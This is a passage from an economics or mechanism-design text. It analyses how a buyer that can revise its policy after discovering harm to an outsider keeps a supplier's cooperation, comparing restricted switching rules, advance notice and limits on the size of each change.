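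These limits assume a supplier that never makes mistakes. A noisy supplier with λ = 5 makes custom parts 98% of the time if the chance of a switch is 10%, but only 73% of the time if it is 40%. The designer should therefore stay well below the limit.

That may still be enough. Suppose there is a 10% chance that custom parts cost an outsider 5 per round, and the designer will find out whether they do after the first few rounds. A buyer that can never revise its policy produces an average total of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A buyer that switches to U if it discovers the harm produces 3 with 90% probability and 2 with 10%, for a long-run average of 2.9. The supplier faces at most a 10% chance of a switch, far below the limit of 50%.

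The supplier will believe that the chance is so low only if the designer restricts the reasons for switching, so that the buyer can't time a switch for its own profit. A good rule names the evidence that permits a change, such as measurements of pollution in the river, and gives the decision to someone who doesn't profit from U.

Advance notice of a switch protects the supplier but harms the outsider. If c is 3, each further round of custom parts produces a total of 0 instead of 2, so five rounds of notice reduce the total by 10. Where a delay could do serious harm, it is better to stop at once and compensate the supplier.

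Another option is to limit the size of each change. Zhang and colleagues include such a limit in their framework, where the leader sets the rules of an economy, and it also works for an agent's policy. If the buyer can lower p by at most 0.1 per round, a supplier facing D knows that p will be at least 0.9 in the next round, and can safely make custom parts. But the limit also slows the correction of a serious mistake. The buyer needs six rounds to bring p below one half, and the supplier has reason to keep making custom parts for the first four and is indifferent in the fifth.
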